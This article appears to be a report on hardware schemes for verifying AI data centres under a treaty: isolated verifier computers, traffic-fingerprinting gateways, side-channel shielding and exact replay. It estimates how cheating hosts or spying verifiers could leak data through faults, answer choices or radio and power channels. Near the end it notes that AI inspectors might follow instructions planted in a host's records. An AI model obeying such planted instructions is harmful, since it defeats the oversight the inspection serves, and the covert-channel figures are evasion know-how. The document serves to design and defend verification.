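The verifier's computer works directly on the host's secrets, and it may output only a verdict that the other computers confirm. If it gives a wrong verdict, the comparison fails and nothing comes out. But the verifier can notice the missing verdict, so if someone had built the computer to fail when it found a certain secret in the records, the failure would reveal that the secret was there.

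Cankaya counts this as a leak of one bit per fault. The proposal is for the two sides to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate, and to investigate if there are more. It does not specify a number. With a limit of zero, any accidental fault would trigger an investigation, while a high limit would let a spy leak more information. Before choosing a limit, engineers would have to test the system long enough to learn how often it fails by accident.

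One bit per fault is too low an estimate if the verifier can see which check failed. A series of 1,000 checks with at most one fault has 1,001 possible outcomes, so the fault can carry about ten bits. If up to ten faults were allowed, they could carry up to 78 bits in total. If the facility reported only the number of failed checks at the end of the series, ten faults could carry no more than about 3.5 bits, not counting what the verifier learned from any investigation. Like other combined verdicts, this total would give the verifier less detail at a later date.

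The host could also abuse the allowance by having its computer disagree when the others were about to report a violation, which would block the verdict. A third party's computer helps show which side's machine is giving the wrong result, but only if both sides accept that the third party is independent. The allowance therefore has to be small enough to limit both spying by the verifier and evasion by the host.

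### Fingerprinting a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed design for the taps, with a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway is mainly meant to stop the host from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work, but it also has to keep the verifier from reading the traffic.

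The gateway removes places where either side could hide a message. Senders can freely choose the values of many technical fields in network traffic, so the gateway overwrites them. It also holds the data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule. Some of the new values have to be random, because an attacker who could predict them could hijack a connection. Neither side can pick the random numbers, since the choice could itself be a message. Each side's device therefore commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them.

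The commitments can also reveal text if each covers too little of it. Nobody can reverse a hash, but a verifier can hash every likely message and look for a match. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each commitment covered one token and nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could read every answer by hashing the whole vocabulary.

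Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip could recover just under seven tokens of ordinary text in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 network packets together, either of which makes blind guessing impractical. A verifier that already had a likely text could still confirm its guess, so each message or group of packets should also contain something the verifier cannot predict.

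For a data centre with 100,000 chips, the host might have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. Compression and better packaging could make the archive much smaller, but it would still hold a year of customers' conversations in one place, and the host would have to protect it from thieves unconnected to the treaty.

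Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only in software. Their simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Faster equipment exists for the separate tasks. The researchers expect a small demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

The largest gap they identify is in the model's answers. If the verifier tolerates small differences when it reruns a model, a cheating host can send a hidden message by choosing between acceptable answers. They estimate that 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures would add only about 1,000 bits a day.

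Exact replay would close the gap in the answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's output exactly repeatable, with little apparent loss of speed. Exact replay would also help protect the host's secrets, because the facility's computers would accidentally produce mismatched results less often, so the two sides could agree on a smaller allowance for faults.

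### Blocking the routes around the taps

Taps are of little use if the host can send data past them by radio, sound or power cable. In *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, examines how to block these side channels without replacing existing equipment.

The study combines several defences. Inspectors look for hidden hardware. Metal enclosures, power filters and breaks in the cooling pipes weaken any signal. Jammers mask what remains with noise, and sensors raise an alarm if they detect anything unexpected.

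The goal is to limit secret traffic to a few thousand bits a second, because stopping it completely would cost far more. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years.

MIRI estimates that the parts for a group of eight server racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. This excludes the cost of guards and inspectors. Taking apart or destroying a sample of ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. The price of the power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers make them mostly by hand and to order. The estimates come from three weeks of desk research without a prototype.

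The study is about a cheating host, but a leak that is harmless in that case may be disastrous if the verifier is spying. At 5,000 bits a second, the 50-page memo in the earlier example would leak in four minutes. Cankaya therefore calls for much stricter protection around the isolated facility, where even a few leaked bits could matter. The facility might fill only three racks, so the host could guard it more closely than a whole data centre.

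If every site had its own facility, the host would have many facilities to protect. A few shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the host would have to send its secrets to them. Cankaya leaves this choice open.

Some of the defences would bring new risks into the host's building, because the verifier would install radio transmitters and sensitive receivers beside the racks. The host can check a commitment against an expected output, but it cannot check the jamming noise this way because it must not be able to predict the noise. The verifier could perhaps commit to the noise in advance and reveal it later for the host to compare with a recording.

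MIRI also suggests deterring cheating by keeping the sensors' sensitivity secret, but a host that fears espionage needs to know how sensitive they are. In Cankaya's design, the sensors send the verifier only an alarm when they detect a violation. This limits what they can reveal. However, a dishonest sensor could send hidden bits through false alarms, just as a computer could through faults, so an allowance for faults would have to cover alarms too.

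### What exists, and what experts doubt

Many of the system's parts are ordinary products. Germany's main stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap, time and record its network traffic, and fibre splitters are widely available. Researchers have reprogrammed a commercial network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic at high speed. Cankaya has demonstrated exact replay with a four-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The isolated facility, the shielded enclosures and the complete system have been proposed but not built.

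Cankaya would replace the facility with zero-knowledge proofs if the computation they require fell far enough. The host could then prove that a certain model had produced an answer without any of the verifier's computers handling the host's secrets. Researchers have proved one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes on a single chip. At that speed, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.03 per cent of the day's work was false.

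If the trend in tests so far continues, each proof for a model 100 times larger would take about ten times as much computing. The standard methods also reveal the model's architecture, which the host may want to keep secret, and they do not reproduce exactly how AI chips round numbers.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, including a hardware specialist who said that security researchers had broken every dedicated security chip they had got hold of. Separate verification devices avoid some of the weaknesses of AI chips, but this warning is a reason not to rely on any single device.

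Another interviewee warned that imitating one AI chip on different hardware takes around 10,000 times as much computing as the original work. If exact replay took that much, checking 3,000 requests a day in Cankaya's example would require about 350 chips' worth of computing for each computer in the facility. A model 100 times larger would require about 35,000 chips' worth, nearly a fifth of the fleet. Cankaya's method imitates only the order of the arithmetic, which should take much less computing, but nobody has yet optimised it for speed. The facility could also use the same type of chip as the host, under the control of each side's simple computer.

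Cankaya posted the draft on the forum LessWrong to invite corrections, and describes its analysis of possible attacks as under-developed. Open questions include how to install and power the facility without giving either side a way to compromise it, and which device should feed in the host's records before a splitter copies them to the three computers. Much data-centre traffic is unrelated to AI models, and it is unclear how much of it a host could explain by rerunning the work. AI inspectors that judge whether a use was permitted might also follow instructions that a cheating host had planted in its records.

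Estimates of how soon such a system could work vary. Harack and colleagues think monitoring devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, and verifying data centres a few years. But Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get around the technical methods until research and infrastructure have progressed substantially.

Baker and colleagues recommend starting with pilot projects, then having leading experts or intelligence agencies attack the designs before mass production. For side channels, Cankaya suggests having attackers play a cheating host that tries to run undeclared work and get the results out. A state deciding whether to admit the equipment would also want a team to play the verifier and try to steal the model.
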